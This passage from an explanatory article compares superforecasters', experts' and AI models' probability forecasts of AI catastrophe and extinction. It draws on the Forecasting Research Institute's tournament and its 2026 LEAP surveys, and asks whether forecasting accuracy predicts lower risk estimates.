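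Participants' written reasons resemble those from 2022. The specialists mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Some pointed to the low base rate of sudden jumps in energy use. There were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could have moved the medians considerably. World energy use could also double without anyone dying. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the two groups disagree mainly about what follows from powerful AI.

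The speed of AI progress does have some bearing on the danger. In a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in different scenarios. The median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and AI remained a capable assistant, and 10% if progress was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt.

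Suppose an expert who accepts those two figures had given the rapid scenario a 10% chance and, after the results in mathematics, raises it to 50%. If the only alternative is slow progress, her forecast of catastrophe rises from 2.8% to 6%. That is roughly double, a large change for four years of news, but the two groups' median forecasts of catastrophe in 2022 differed more than fivefold.

The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median probability was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. So the superforecasters don't think AI is harmless, but they may find 800 million deaths much harder to believe in than 50.

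### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found no pattern when it compared the groups' forecasts of disasters by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had consistently given lower risks, or higher ones, their record would have been a reason to trust that side.

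Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers had given lower risk forecasts, so reciprocal scoring had seemed to support those forecasts. But participants who were best at predicting events, such as changes in the cost of hydrogen, had not given lower forecasts, which removes some of that support. Predicting colleagues' answers and predicting events are evidently different skills.

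The lack of a correlation is weak evidence by itself. With only 38 questions, luck can affect the scores a lot, and a combined score can hide a pattern within one subject. Someone who was right about AI and wrong about carbon capture would get a middling score, though only the AI result has much to do with AI risk.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one. Otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters' view only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

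### Newer forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

LEAP's experts also forecast AI catastrophe without assuming any particular rate of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians beside those of four leading AI models, which the institute now regularly asks for forecasts.

| Forecasts of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
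|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The newer experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 less than half the probability that the 2022 specialists did, even though AI had improved faster than either of the tournament's groups expected. Most of the new panel works outside computer science, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The institute's account of the survey reports only experts' catastrophe forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the gap with superforecasters has narrowed.

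The AI models' figure for 2100 is almost the same as the 2022 specialists'. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which is a reason to take such forecasts seriously. But the models may have learned from the tournament's published results, in which case their agreement with the specialists isn't independent evidence. The four models also disagreed with each other, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

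Neither superforecasters nor AI specialists appear to have produced a newer group median for extinction, though individuals still give estimates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. That is more than three times the specialists' 2022 median, but several tournament participants gave figures as high, and one researcher's opinion doesn't show how the group's views have changed.

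Other recent surveys use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. An outcome qualified if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious harm that is harder to measure. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 times as many deaths, and the survey's financial threshold could be met without any.
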